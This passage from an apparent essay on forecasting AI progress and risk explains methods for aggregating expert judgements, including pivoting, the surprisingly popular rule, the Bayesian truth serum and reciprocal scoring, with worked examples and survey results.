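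The tournament also shows that combining forecasts can help even when forecasters share some errors. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters, so some of their errors must have cancelled out. But the median was no more accurate than a simple formula that extended the existing trend.

Accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk, so an organiser can't use accuracy scores to decide whether the worried or the sceptical members deserve more weight.

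More recent forecasts show the same tendency. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, LEAP's experts were asked in late 2025 to predict AI's best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. However, the top quarter of superforecasters on the panel had expected at least 60% by 2030.

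In spring 2026, LEAP asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. These three very different groups gave nearly the same answer. Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left for AI to exceed the forecasts.

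The same survey repeated a 2025 question about how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, rated on a ten-point scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Shared news may well have moved both groups, but individuals changed their forecasts in different directions, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than a point and 11% lowering theirs by that much.

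In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast, higher than most, was that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94% by September.

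The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In Grace's survey from late 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

Todd's explanation of these misses shows how careful forecasters can make the same error without copying one another. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and then the faster trend continued. Todd had also treated a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% as a small step, when it represented about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Other forecasters who looked at the same graphs could have made the same compromise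 and the same misreading.

Not all the forecasts were too low. Todd notes that most forecasters, including Todd, rightly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far. Todd's median forecast for AI companies' revenue, $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, may turn out to be too high. These forecasts are also one writer's selection, not a systematic sample.

Some people who are especially worried about AI have made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress too soon. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI progress speeding up dramatically and leading to superintelligence within a few years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write it, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026. The scenario isn't directly comparable with a survey,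 because it described the single course of events its writers thought most likely, which they expected to be faster than their median forecast. Even so, the result suggests that a panel of safety researchers might not share the wider profession's tendency to expect too little from AI, and might expect too much.

An organiser therefore can't correct a safety panel by assuming it will underestimate AI as LEAP's experts did. The surprisingly popular rule would correct a shared lean only if respondents expected the lean to affect the votes, as they do in the example of the influential paper. They would find it hard to anticipate a lean that comes from a reasonable reading of the same graphs. Someone who thinks the sensible forecast is halfway between two trends has little reason to see a colleague's identical answer as a sign of a shared mistake.

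## Extending the method from votes to probabilities and dates

The surprisingly popular rule works on votes, but AI safety surveys mostly ask for probabilities and dates. A cutoff, such as whether the risk is above 5%, can turn a probability into a vote, but estimates of 6% and 90% then count as the same vote.

Several researchers have therefore extended the idea to numerical estimates. Each respondent gives a best estimate and predicts the others' average estimate. *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* (Palley, 2016) proposed a method called pivoting, which uses the average estimate and the average prediction to correct for shared evidence. Palley and Soll published the method in 2019 in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*.

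### Removing the shared evidence from an average

Suppose the evidence that everyone shares points to a value *s*. Each respondent also has private evidence and gives it a weight of *w*, which leaves a weight of 1 − *w* for the shared evidence. The private evidence varies from person to person, but in a large panel it averages out to the best estimate, *T*. The panel's average estimate is then

*m* = (1 − *w*)*s* + *wT*.

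This average is too close to *s*, because every respondent has included the shared evidence.

Respondents know that their colleagues also rely on *s*, but not what private evidence their colleagues have. Their best guess about that evidence is their own estimate of the answer. Someone whose estimate is *x* therefore predicts an average of (1 − *w*)*s* + *wx*, and the average of everyone's predictions is

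*p* = (1 − *w*)*s* + *wm*.

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes *s* and leaves *m* − *p* = *w*(*T* − *m*), so

*T* = *m* + (*m* − *p*)/*w*.

For example, suppose the shared evidence suggests a 10% risk, the private evidence averages 30%, and *w* is 0.4. The average estimate is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18%, and the average prediction is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 18 = 13.2%. Dividing the difference of 4.8 points by 0.4 gives 12 points, and adding this to the average estimate gives the best estimate, 30%.

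A small panel needs slightly less correction, because the shared evidence still deserves some weight. When *w* is 0.4, the shared evidence is worth 1.5 times as much as one person's private evidence. With 15 people, it should get 1.5/16.5, or about 9%, of the total weight, so the best estimate is 28% instead of 30%.

Recruiting more people doesn't remove the error in the average. Peker (2022), in *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem*, gives this error as (1 − *qw*)(*s* − *T*), where *q* is the fraction of the panel that has any private evidence. In the example everyone has private evidence, so the average is 12 points too low. If only half the panel had any, the average would be 14%, or 16 points too low, whether the panel had 50 members or 5,000. The correction would still work if the organiser divided by *qw* instead of *w*.

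### How large a correction to make

The organiser knows *m* and *p* but not *w*. Palley and Soll's cautious version, the minimal pivot, sets *w* to 1 and adds the difference between the two averages. In the example this gives 18 + 4.8 = 22.8%. Since *w* can't be more than 1, this is the smallest correction the model allows.

*Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) recommends adding twice the difference, which gives 27.6%. If the difference is *d*, the right correction is at least *d*, so a correction of 2*d* can overshoot by at most *d*. In that worst case the uncorrected average was also wrong by *d*, so the error is no larger than before. In every other case the corrected figure is closer to the best estimate. Rilling proves that 2 is the largest multiple for which this holds in a large panel, whatever the values of *q* and *w*.

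The guarantee assumes that respondents predict one another as well as their evidence allows. If the panel in the example wrongly predicted that its average estimate would be 23%, the minimal pivot would lower the estimate from 18% to 13% and Rilling's version would lower it to 8%, even though the best estimate is 30%. Larger corrections magnify such mistakes, so they call for caution when a group may misjudge its own average.

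The organiser could also try to estimate *w* from the answers. Respondents who estimate *x* should predict (1 − *w*)*s* + *wx*, so a plot of predictions against estimates should form a line with slope *w*. If *w* is 0.4, someone whose estimate is 10 points higher than a colleague's should predict a group average that is 4 points higher than the colleague predicts.

Fifteen people are too few to measure this slope well. If their estimates typically differ from the average by 10 points, and their predictions typically miss the line by 10 points, the standard error of the slope is about 0.27. An estimate of *w* one standard error too low changes the answer from 30% to 54%, and one equally too high changes it to 25%. In about one panel in ten, the slope would be negative or so small that the formula gave a risk above 100%. With 150 people, a typical error in the slope would leave the answer between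 28% and 33%.

Some errors in the slope remain even with a larger panel. If people project their own opinions onto others more than they should, the line is too steep and the correction too small. Careless or rounded estimates flatten the line and make the correction too large.

### Finding the best estimate among the respondents

Two other methods avoid estimating *w*. Both use the fact that, in this model, the people who make good predictions also make good estimates. In the example, a respondent who estimates 30% predicts an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18%, which is correct, while one who estimates 10% predicts an average of 10%, which is too low.

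In *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*, Palley and Satopää (2023) use respondents' predictions of the panel's average estimate to decide how much weight each respondent gets. They choose weights that bring the weighted average of the predictions as close as possible to the panel's actual average. For example, weights that give an average prediction of 18% might give 30% when applied to respondents' own estimates. Many sets of weights could meet this criterion, and choosing among them is hard in a small panel. The software's manual page, *Knowledge-Weighted Estimate* (R Documentation), gives a minimum of five or six respondents, but a reliable result is likely to need far more.

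*Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments* (Peker, 2022) uses a simpler count. The people who predict an average above 18% are the ones who estimate more than 30%, so the two groups are the same size. If a fifth of the panel predicts too high an average, the organiser can look for the value that a fifth of the estimates exceed. That value is always close to an estimate someone gave, so the method needs enough different estimates to choose from.

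### Results with coins, groceries and trivia

Palley and Soll's first experiment reproduced the model with biased coins. Online participants saw the results of sample flips and estimated how many of 100 new flips would be heads. Everyone saw one shared sample. In one version everyone also saw a private sample, and in another only some people did. In a third, some people saw a second sample, which was the same for all of them.

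Rilling compared the methods on these coins and on nine other sets of questions. The table shows how much each method reduced the root mean squared error, compared with the plain average, in seven of the twelve sets. This measure penalises large mistakes heavily.

| Questions | Minimal pivot | Rilling's pivot | Palley and Satopää's weights | Peker's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, everyone has a private sample | 29% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
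| Coins, some have a private sample | 16% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Coins, some have the same extra sample | 8% | 8% | 7% | 13% |
| Grocery prices | 7% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Calories in pictured food | 5% | 9% | 6% | 4% |
| Basketball tournament, round of 64 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Hardest general knowledge questions | 4% | 8% | 6% | 4% |

Rilling's pivot was the most accurate method on eight of the twelve sets and beat the plain average on all of them. The best multiple of the difference, calculated afterwards from the true answers, was above 2 on nine sets and above 5 on six, which suggests that even the doubled correction is usually too small. However, shared evidence may not explain all of the gain, because seven of the sets had yes-or-no outcomes, where moving a cautious average towards 0 or 1 often helps for other reasons.

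The third row is the most relevant to AI safety because the people with extra evidence all had the same evidence, like researchers who have read the same unpublished result. Three of the four methods gained much less here than when the evidence was independent, and Rilling found no statistically significant improvement over the plain average for any of the four. In basketball, as in the earlier football studies, asking for predictions helped little.

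The best method also depends on the size of the panel. Peker drew random groups of 10 to 100 people from the two coin experiments with independent private samples. The counting method had the lowest average error in groups of more than 30. In large groups, its typical error was 7% or 8% lower than that of the minimal pivot and the weighting method. A panel of a dozen safety researchers would do better with one of the pivots, which need only two averages.

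### Choosing between ranges of dates

A date can also be treated as a choice between ranges, such as before 2030, 2030 to 2040, and later. The surprisingly popular rule is guaranteed to work only with two possible answers, but Chen and colleagues designed a method for any number of answers. Respondents give a probability for each range and predict the whole panel's average probabilities. For each range, the method calculates what the panel's average would be if that range were correct. It then picks the range whose expected average is closest to the actual one.

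Suppose the possible dates are split into two ranges, "before 2040" and "2040 or later". One respondent gives "before 2040" a probability of 70% and predicts a panel average of 52%, while another gives it 20% and predicts 37%. Let *a* be the panel average if "before 2040" is correct, and *b* the average if it isn't. The first respondent's prediction should equal 0.7*a* + 0.3*b*, and the second's should equal 0.2*a* + 0.8*b*. Solving these gives *a* = 61% and *b* = 31%. If the panel's actual average is 58%, the method picks "before 2040". With more respondents, it fits a line through all their answers.

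This method can work even when people share some misjudgement. If everyone overestimated both averages by 10 points, the calculation would give 71% and 41%. An actual average of 61% would still be closer to 71%, so the method would pick the correct range. In general, the average errors for the two cases must add up to less than the distance between the true averages, which is 30 points here.

However, for the example above, Chen and colleagues' formula requires more than 2,000 respondents to guarantee the right choice 95% of the time. The formula assumes very unfavourable conditions, so a smaller panel might do well in practice, but without that guarantee.

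A 2026 version of the paper reports an experiment with 199 people recruited at the National University of Singapore. Each person saw ten from a set of 20 digital artworks sold as non-fungible tokens (NFTs), and divided 100% probability among four price ranges for each one. They also predicted the average answer and took a short quiz about NFTs, and the researchers used the quiz to reduce the effect of noise in the estimates. The new method was off by 1.25 price ranges on average, compared with 1.50 for choosing the range with the highest average probability.

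That is an improvement, but not an impressive one. The method chose the right range for only 5 of the 20 artworks, the number expected from random guessing, and it missed all four of the most expensive ones. Always choosing the second-cheapest range would have reduced the average error to 0.85. When Chen and colleagues grouped the ranges into "low" and "high", their method got 12 artworks right and a version of the surprisingly popular rule got 10. That difference could easily be due to chance.

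### Turning votes into a probability

McCoy and Prelec kept yes-or-no questions but replaced the verdict with a probability. The unknowns in their hierarchical model are the correct answer, the prior, how people would vote in each possible world, and the amount of noise in their votes and predictions. A computer tries many combinations of values for these unknowns and favours those that best fit the panel's responses. If "yes" is correct in 80% of the combinations it keeps, the model gives "yes" a probability of 80%.

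On the 490 questions from the 2017 experiments, the model made 27% fewer errors than the majority. Its answers did not differ significantly from those of the surprisingly popular rule, as expected, since both use the same idea. The model's advantage is that it can express doubt. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and what turned out to be true, was better than the rule's in all seven studies. The comparison treated each of the rule's verdicts as completely certain, so its mistakes were bound to score badly.

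To check the model, McCoy and Prelec also compared the priors it inferred for the questions about state capitals with the number of web pages that mentioned the city and state together, a rough measure of what everyone knows. The two were moderately correlated. When they removed people's predictions from the model, its answers became almost identical to the majority's.

The model can combine several questions to estimate each person's expertise, even if the organiser doesn't know any of the answers. These estimates correlated at 0.79 with people's actual accuracy. This could be useful for a panel of AI safety researchers, who rarely have a track record on the questions that matter. But the model assumes that respondents receive their evidence independently, so it could wrongly rate people who share an error as experts.

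If a panel votes on whether the risk of extinction is above 5%, a model output of 80% means there is an 80% probability that "above 5%" is the better answer. It is not an estimate of the extinction risk.

### Estimates of extinction risk

Asking for a direct estimate of the risk creates a different problem, because the answers are usually very uneven. If a panel of 15 gives 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 15, 30, 60 and 90%, the mean is 16% but the median is 5%, because the three highest answers make up three quarters of the total.

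If a panel's median answer is 5% and its mean is 16%, a question about the "average" answer is ambiguous. Many respondents would probably picture a typical colleague and predict about 5%. The organiser would compare this with the mean and find a difference of 11 points. The minimal pivot would then raise the estimate to 27%, and Rilling's would raise it to 38%. The whole correction would come from a misunderstanding about the word "average", because the panel would have predicted its own median correctly.

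A few very high answers have little effect on a median, but if a panel has two camps, the median can jump from one camp's answer to the other's. Suppose every concerned member gave 20% and every sceptic gave 0.12%, the figures for those groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project. A panel of 8 concerned members and 14 sceptics would have a mean of 7.3% and a median of 0.12%. With 14 concerned members and 8 sceptics, the mean would be 12.8% and the median 20%. Neither the mean nor the median summarises such a panel well, and a correction based on either would depend heavily on how well the members had guessed the size of each camp.

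Corrections can also produce impossible answers. If the mean estimate is 3% and the mean prediction is 8%, the minimal pivot gives −2%. Rilling replaces results below 0% with 0% and results above 100% with 100%. That is reasonable for a trivia question, but it could produce an extinction risk of exactly zero even if nobody on the panel was certain that extinction wouldn't happen. Peker's counting method always stays between 0% and 100% because it selects from the estimates people gave.

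One possible remedy is to ask respondents to predict the median and make the correction in odds, which can't fall below zero. If the actual median is 3% (odds of about 0.031) and the predicted median is 8% (odds of about 0.087), multiplying 0.031 by 0.031/0.087 gives odds of 0.011, or a risk of about 1.1%. This method treats a change from 1% to 2% as roughly equal to one from 10% to 18%, which suits small risks better. But the derivation above applies to averages, so it would carry over only if the estimates were spread fairly evenly around their median on this scale, and none of these experiments tested it.

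The minimal pivot can also produce impossible dates. If a panel's members expect human-level AI in 6 years on average, but predict that the panel's average answer will be 16, the pivot puts it 4 years in the past. Some respondents may answer "never", which can't be included in a mean but can still be counted in a median.

In Palley and Soll's coin experiment, both estimates and predictions drifted towards 50%, perhaps because people expect coins to be fair. The minimal pivot helped most with coins that were nearly fair and least with those that almost always landed on the same side. This is another reason for caution about applying the correction to small probabilities, such as the risk of extinction, which most AI researchers put near the low end of the scale.

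## Incentives for honest answers and honest predictions

All the methods so far assume that people vote and predict honestly. Members of an AI safety panel may have reasons not to. An employee of an AI company may own shares that would lose value if the panel called the company's model dangerous, and a researcher funded to study a risk may not want colleagues to call it negligible. Others may have nothing to gain personally but believe that the wrong verdict would be a disaster.

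One or two dishonest predictions can change the result. Suppose 20 people vote on whether a model is safe to release. "Yes" gets 45% of the votes, but the average prediction was 48%, so the surprisingly popular rule selects "no". Now suppose that two supporters of "yes", who honestly expected it to get 70%, write 10% instead. The average prediction falls to 42%, and "yes" wins without anyone changing a vote. One of them could have done this alone by writing 0%, which would have lowered the average to 44.5%. Nobody could prove that either figure was a lie, because a prediction is only a guess.

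Supporters of "no" can do the same in the other direction. If all the "yes" voters predict that 0% will vote "yes" and all the "no" voters predict 100%, the average prediction equals the vote share of "no". "Yes" then wins only if it has more votes than "no", so the rule becomes a majority vote.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, tries to make honesty pay. Each respondent gives an answer, *k*, and predicts the share of the panel that will give each possible answer. The respondent then receives

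score = ln(*x*ₖ/*y*ₖ) + Σ *x*ⱼ ln(*p*ⱼ/*x*ⱼ).

Here *x*ₖ is the share of the panel that gave answer *k*, and *y*ₖ is the geometric mean of the shares that people predicted for it. (The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so for 20% and 45% it is 30%.) In the second part, *p*ⱼ is the respondent's own prediction for answer *j*, and the sum covers all possible answers. Prelec lets the organiser give the second part more or less weight.

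The first part, the information score, rewards answers that are more common than predicted. Suppose 40% of a panel vote "no" when everyone predicted 25% would. The "no" voters each score ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. The other 60% vote "yes", against a predicted 75%, so they each score ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22.

The second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. Its maximum is zero, for a perfect prediction. In this example everyone gets 0.4 × ln(0.25/0.40) + 0.6 × ln(0.75/0.60) = −0.05, which gives "no" voters a total of 0.42 and "yes" voters a total of −0.28. The whole panel's scores add up to zero, so one respondent's score can rise only if others' scores fall.

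The second part makes it best to predict what you really expect, because any other figure lowers your expected score. It is less obvious why the first part makes it best to vote honestly, especially for someone who expects to lose the vote. The Philadelphia model shows how it works. In a large panel of honest people, the information scores would be:

| | Voting "yes" | Voting "no" |
|---|---|---|
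| If Philadelphia is the capital | 0.11 | −1.13 |
| If it isn't | −0.19 | 0.62 |

A respondent whose signal points to "no" thinks there is a 5/6 chance that Philadelphia isn't the capital. She expects 71% of the panel to vote "yes", but expects the others to overestimate that share. Her expected score is 5/6 × 0.62 − 1/6 × 1.13 = 0.32 if she votes "no" and −0.14 if she votes "yes". A respondent whose signal points to "yes" also does best by voting honestly, with an expected score of 0.01 for "yes" and −0.55 for "no".

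Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. There are other equilibria. For example, if all respondents voted for the opposite of what they believed and predicted the votes accordingly, they would expect the same scores as if they had all been honest, and a single honest respondent would expect a lower score. Prelec proved that no equilibrium gives people a higher expected information score than honesty, which is a reason to hope that they will settle on it.

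### Small panels

Prelec's proof requires a panel so large that chance hardly affects the vote shares. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) shows that the scoring can reward lying when the panel has only three people. In its example, a respondent with a "yes" signal thinks each of the others has a 76% chance of having one too. In a very large panel, she would expect a score of 0.19 for honesty and −0.24 for lying about her signal. With three people, she would expect −0.45 for honesty and 0.30 for lying.

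The formula for small panels adds an imaginary vote for each answer, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With three people, each comparison uses the two imaginary votes and one real vote, so the recorded share of "yes" is at most two thirds. People with a "yes" signal predict 76%, so "yes" looks less popular than they predicted even when the real vote is for it. The number of people needed to avoid such problems depends on the prior, which the organiser doesn't know.

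Witkowski and Parkes designed another scoring rule that makes honesty an equilibrium for any panel of three or more. To score Anna, the organiser picks two other members, Ben and Carla, and takes Ben's prediction of the percentage who will vote "yes". The organiser raises this figure if Anna votes "yes" and lowers it by the same amount if she votes "no". The amount is the figure's distance from 0% or from 100%, whichever is smaller. Anna scores higher the better the adjusted figure predicts Carla's vote, and also the better her own prediction does.

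For example, if Ben predicts 34% and Anna votes "yes", the organiser raises the figure to 68%. If Carla votes "yes", Anna gets 0.90 points out of a possible 1 for this figure. A "yes" signal gives Anna a reason to think Carla is more likely to vote "yes" than Ben's prediction implies, so Anna wants the organiser to raise his figure. In the example where the original formula failed, she expects 0.79 points for an honest vote and 0.66 for a dishonest one. Nobody's score can be negative, whereas in Prelec's version a respondent can lose an unlimited number of points for one prediction of 0% or 100%.

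The method handles only yes-or-no questions, although *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) extended it to more answers. The original method also assumes a common prior. Witkowski and Parkes have a version without this assumption, but the organiser has to question people before and after they receive their evidence. That rules out most opinion polls, because people already have their opinions when the poll begins. This version might suit a panel that is about to read a new safety report.

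### When respondents care about the verdict

All these scoring rules assume that respondents care only about their scores. Suppose the two people who wrote 10% instead of 70% had been paid $100 per point under Prelec's formula. Each would have expected to lose about $103 by giving the false prediction, but would have lost only $27 because the actual vote was 45%. Neither sum is likely to deter someone whose company is waiting to release a product.

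Schoenebeck and Tao therefore tried to remove the reason to lie instead of paying people to be honest. Their voting mechanism separates people who would want the same decision whatever the facts from those whose preference depends on the facts. A panel deciding whether to recommend a model's release could use it as follows:

1. Each member says "definitely release", "definitely don't release", or whether the evidence has made them more or less inclined to release the model.
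2. If more than half the panel is committed to the same decision, that decision wins.
3. Otherwise, the organiser counts "definitely release" and "more inclined" as votes for release. The uncommitted members predict the share of such votes.
4. The organiser enters a prediction of 0% for everyone committed to release and 100% for everyone committed against it.
5. Release wins if its vote share is higher than the median prediction.

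Step 4 gives committed people the prediction that most helps their side, so they gain nothing by lying. Suppose 21 people vote. Four are committed to release and three are committed against it. Of the other 14, six have become more inclined to release and predict 45%, while eight have become less inclined and predict 40%. Release wins because it gets 10 of the 21 votes, or 48%, and the median prediction is only 40%. The three opponents can't change this result, because the organiser has already counted their votes against release and entered their predictions as 100%.

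The median also limits the influence of a few extreme predictions. Writing 10% instead of 70% can lower an average a lot, but it moves only one prediction from the upper half to the lower half. Schoenebeck and Tao prove that in a large panel, even a group of people who plan their answers together can gain almost nothing by misreporting.

The proof requires everyone to know how many voters are committed to each side. If they don't, no method that treats all voters alike can guarantee both honesty and the right decision. Schoenebeck and Tao prove this with an example in which a sixth of open-minded voters see a favourable sign if a job candidate is good, and none do if the candidate is bad. Suppose the candidate is bad but a third of the voters secretly want to accept anyway. If they pretend to be open-minded and half of them report a favourable sign, the organiser receives favourable reports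 from a sixth of all voters, the same share as if every voter were open-minded and honest and the candidate were good.

This is a serious problem for AI safety panels. Members may know which colleagues have taken strong public positions, but others who have privately made up their minds can still claim to be undecided. The mechanism is also designed to reach the decision most members would want if they knew the facts, which may not be the safest one.

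### Whether incentives change answers

*Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices with Incentives for Truth Telling* (John, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2012) reports the best-known experiment on the truth serum. The researchers asked nearly 6,000 academic psychologists in the United States about their own misconduct. The 2,155 who responded said whether they had ever engaged in each of ten practices and estimated how many colleagues had. The researchers promised everyone a donation to charity, but told a randomly chosen group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were, as measured by the truth serum.

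| Practice admitted | Ordinary survey | With the truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Not reporting all of a study's measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |

The incentive had the most effect on the practices that psychologists found hardest to defend, where one would expect the most lying. Nobody checked the answers, but people rarely confess to misconduct they haven't committed, so the higher admission rates are probably closer to the truth. It is less clear that the formula itself caused the increase, because respondents had to take the researchers' word that it rewarded honesty. Any credible promise to reward honesty might have worked as well.

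Frank and colleagues (2017) tested the truth serum in online surveys where they knew roughly what the overall results would be if everyone told the truth. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) notes that it made people more honest there too. These results suggest that the truth serum could help with sensitive questions, such as whether employees of AI companies have seen colleagues skip safety tests. An employee knows the answer to that question and only has to be willing to give it. Honesty helps much less with a question such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe, because a sincere answer may still be wrong.

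### Paying people to match another group

Karger and colleagues developed reciprocal scoring for questions that nobody can settle in time to reward good answers. They divide forecasters with strong track records into two groups and pay each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. Unlike the truth serum, reciprocal scoring gives no bonus for surprisingly common answers, and it is much more like Keynes's newspaper competition.

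Karger and colleagues accept that forecasters could agree on an answer without researching it. Suppose three forecasters win a prize if they all give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all write zero, all write 100 million after a quick search, or all write 500 million after careful research. In each case, no forecaster would gain by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that one of the three will always do the research, only the careful answer remains stable. But this requires them to expect that anyone who studies the question carefully will reach the same answer, and experts on AI risk plainly disagree with each other.

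A forecaster with private information also has a reason to ignore it if the other group is unlikely to have it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large groups. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a certain article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. In a group of six, the chance is 53%. If the information is a test result that a company keeps secret, the chance that everyone in the group lacks it could be close to 100%.

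They also present a model in which forecasters do best by reporting their honest estimates, but it assumes that the forecasters share no evidence pointing to a particular answer. When they do share such evidence, reciprocal scoring can pay them to move towards that answer, whereas pivoting corrects for the shared evidence. In the earlier example of pivoting, the shared evidence suggested a risk of 10%, the best estimate was 30%, and the panel's honest estimates averaged 18%. People paid only to match those estimates would report what they predicted the estimates to be, which averaged 13.2%. If they realised that everyone else was doing this too, their answers would fall to 11.3% on average, and after more rounds of the same reasoning they would all say 10%.

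The experimental results are more favourable. In one experiment, 1,284 online participants forecast things such as oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. Karger and colleagues offered one group prizes for accuracy and another group prizes for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, and awarded a third group's prizes at random. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which also used people's ranges of uncertainty, the group paid for matching did slightly worse than the group paid for accuracy. The superforecasters were more accurate than all three groups on the main measure, so matching them was a good way to be right. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the panel members share a mistake.

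In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect COVID-19 deaths in the United States, and were paid based on how closely they matched the other team. The teams had no contact, but they ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Their agreement didn't prevent a large shared error. Without any new policy, the median forecast was about 280,000 deaths in 2020 and 110,000 in 2021, but the actual figures were just under 379,000 for 2020 and 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021.

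Afterwards, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their true beliefs. On average, they estimated the difference at 15%.

### Reciprocal scoring and the risk from AI

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend using measures like this alongside ordinary accuracy scores, because existential risk offers so little feedback. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did so that year, using reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. It changed the method by asking participants to give their own forecasts and separately predict those of the experts and the superforecasters. Scores depended on the predictions, which removed the incentive to copy the other group but also meant that participants weren't directly rewarded for their own forecasts.

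The Forecasting Research Institute found that people with higher reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. The table compares each group's median forecasts with those of the top-scoring fifth. The forecasts are for AI causing a catastrophe (the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years) or extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) by 2100.

| | Catastrophe, all | Catastrophe, top fifth | Extinction, all | Extinction, top fifth |
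|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 1.82% | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 3% | 0.24% |

If people who predict others well also predict the future well, the lower estimates deserve more weight. The Forecasting Research Institute cites some evidence of this link for short-range forecasts but doesn't know whether it holds over decades. The top fifth of the AI experts also included only five people. The superforecasters outscored the experts only because they predicted other superforecasters better, and the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may simply have known each other's views.

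Projection could produce the same pattern. The participants most worried about AI tended to overestimate other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. Suppose the median forecast is 3%, and everyone's prediction of it is halfway between 3% and their own estimate. Someone who estimates 1% predicts 2% and is off by one point, while someone who estimates 51% predicts 27% and is off by 24. The first person gets a much better reciprocal score even if the true risk is 51%. A score that measures closeness to the median will tend to favour people who are already near it.

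The questions resolved so far give little reason to trust the higher-scoring group more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 resolved questions, but superforecasters did worse on those about AI progress.

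## What happened when AI researchers predicted each other's answers

Participants in the forecasting tournament predicted one another's probabilities. The NLP Community Metasurvey, which ran in May and June 2022, is the best source for AI researchers' votes and their predictions of those votes. NLP stands for natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language.

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) ran the survey reported in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* because they suspected that researchers were wasting effort defending positions that most of their colleagues already accepted, and building arguments on premises that many colleagues rejected. They took the idea from a survey of philosophers, whose organisers thought that a field's received wisdom may rest on "what most people think most people think". They designed the survey to find out where NLP researchers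 were wrong about one another's views, not where they were wrong about AI.

### Applying the rule to 32 statements

For each of the survey's 32 statements, respondents chose "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". They had to pick a side unless they opted out. They then estimated what percentage of active NLP researchers would agree, by choosing one of five bands (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). Michael and colleagues scored each band at its midpoint, so a prediction of 20–40% counts as 30%.

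Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. The published results cover only these 327, about 5% of all researchers who met that requirement.

Michael and colleagues mention the surprisingly popular rule when they discuss the survey's limitations. They note that their data show which answers were more popular than expected, but decline to treat those answers as true. They don't list the rule's answers, so the table's last column is a new calculation from their percentages. The table includes 17 of the 32 statements, among them every one where the rule and the majority didn't simply agree.

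| Statement (shortened) | Vote share | Predicted share | Majority | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% | Disagree | Disagree |
| Some important problems will require explicit linguistic structure | 50% | 38% | Tie | Agree |
| Some important problems will require inductive biases designed by experts | 51% | 37% | Agree | Agree |
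| Linguistics or cognitive science will inspire one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 | 61% | 42% | Agree | Agree |
| Industry will produce the most-cited papers of the next ten years | 86% | 64% | Agree | Agree |
| NLP funding and jobs will fall by half within ten years | 30% | 38% | Disagree | Disagree |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be a priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% | Agree | Agree |
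| Recent large models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% | Agree | No answer |
| Automation could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% | Agree | Agree |
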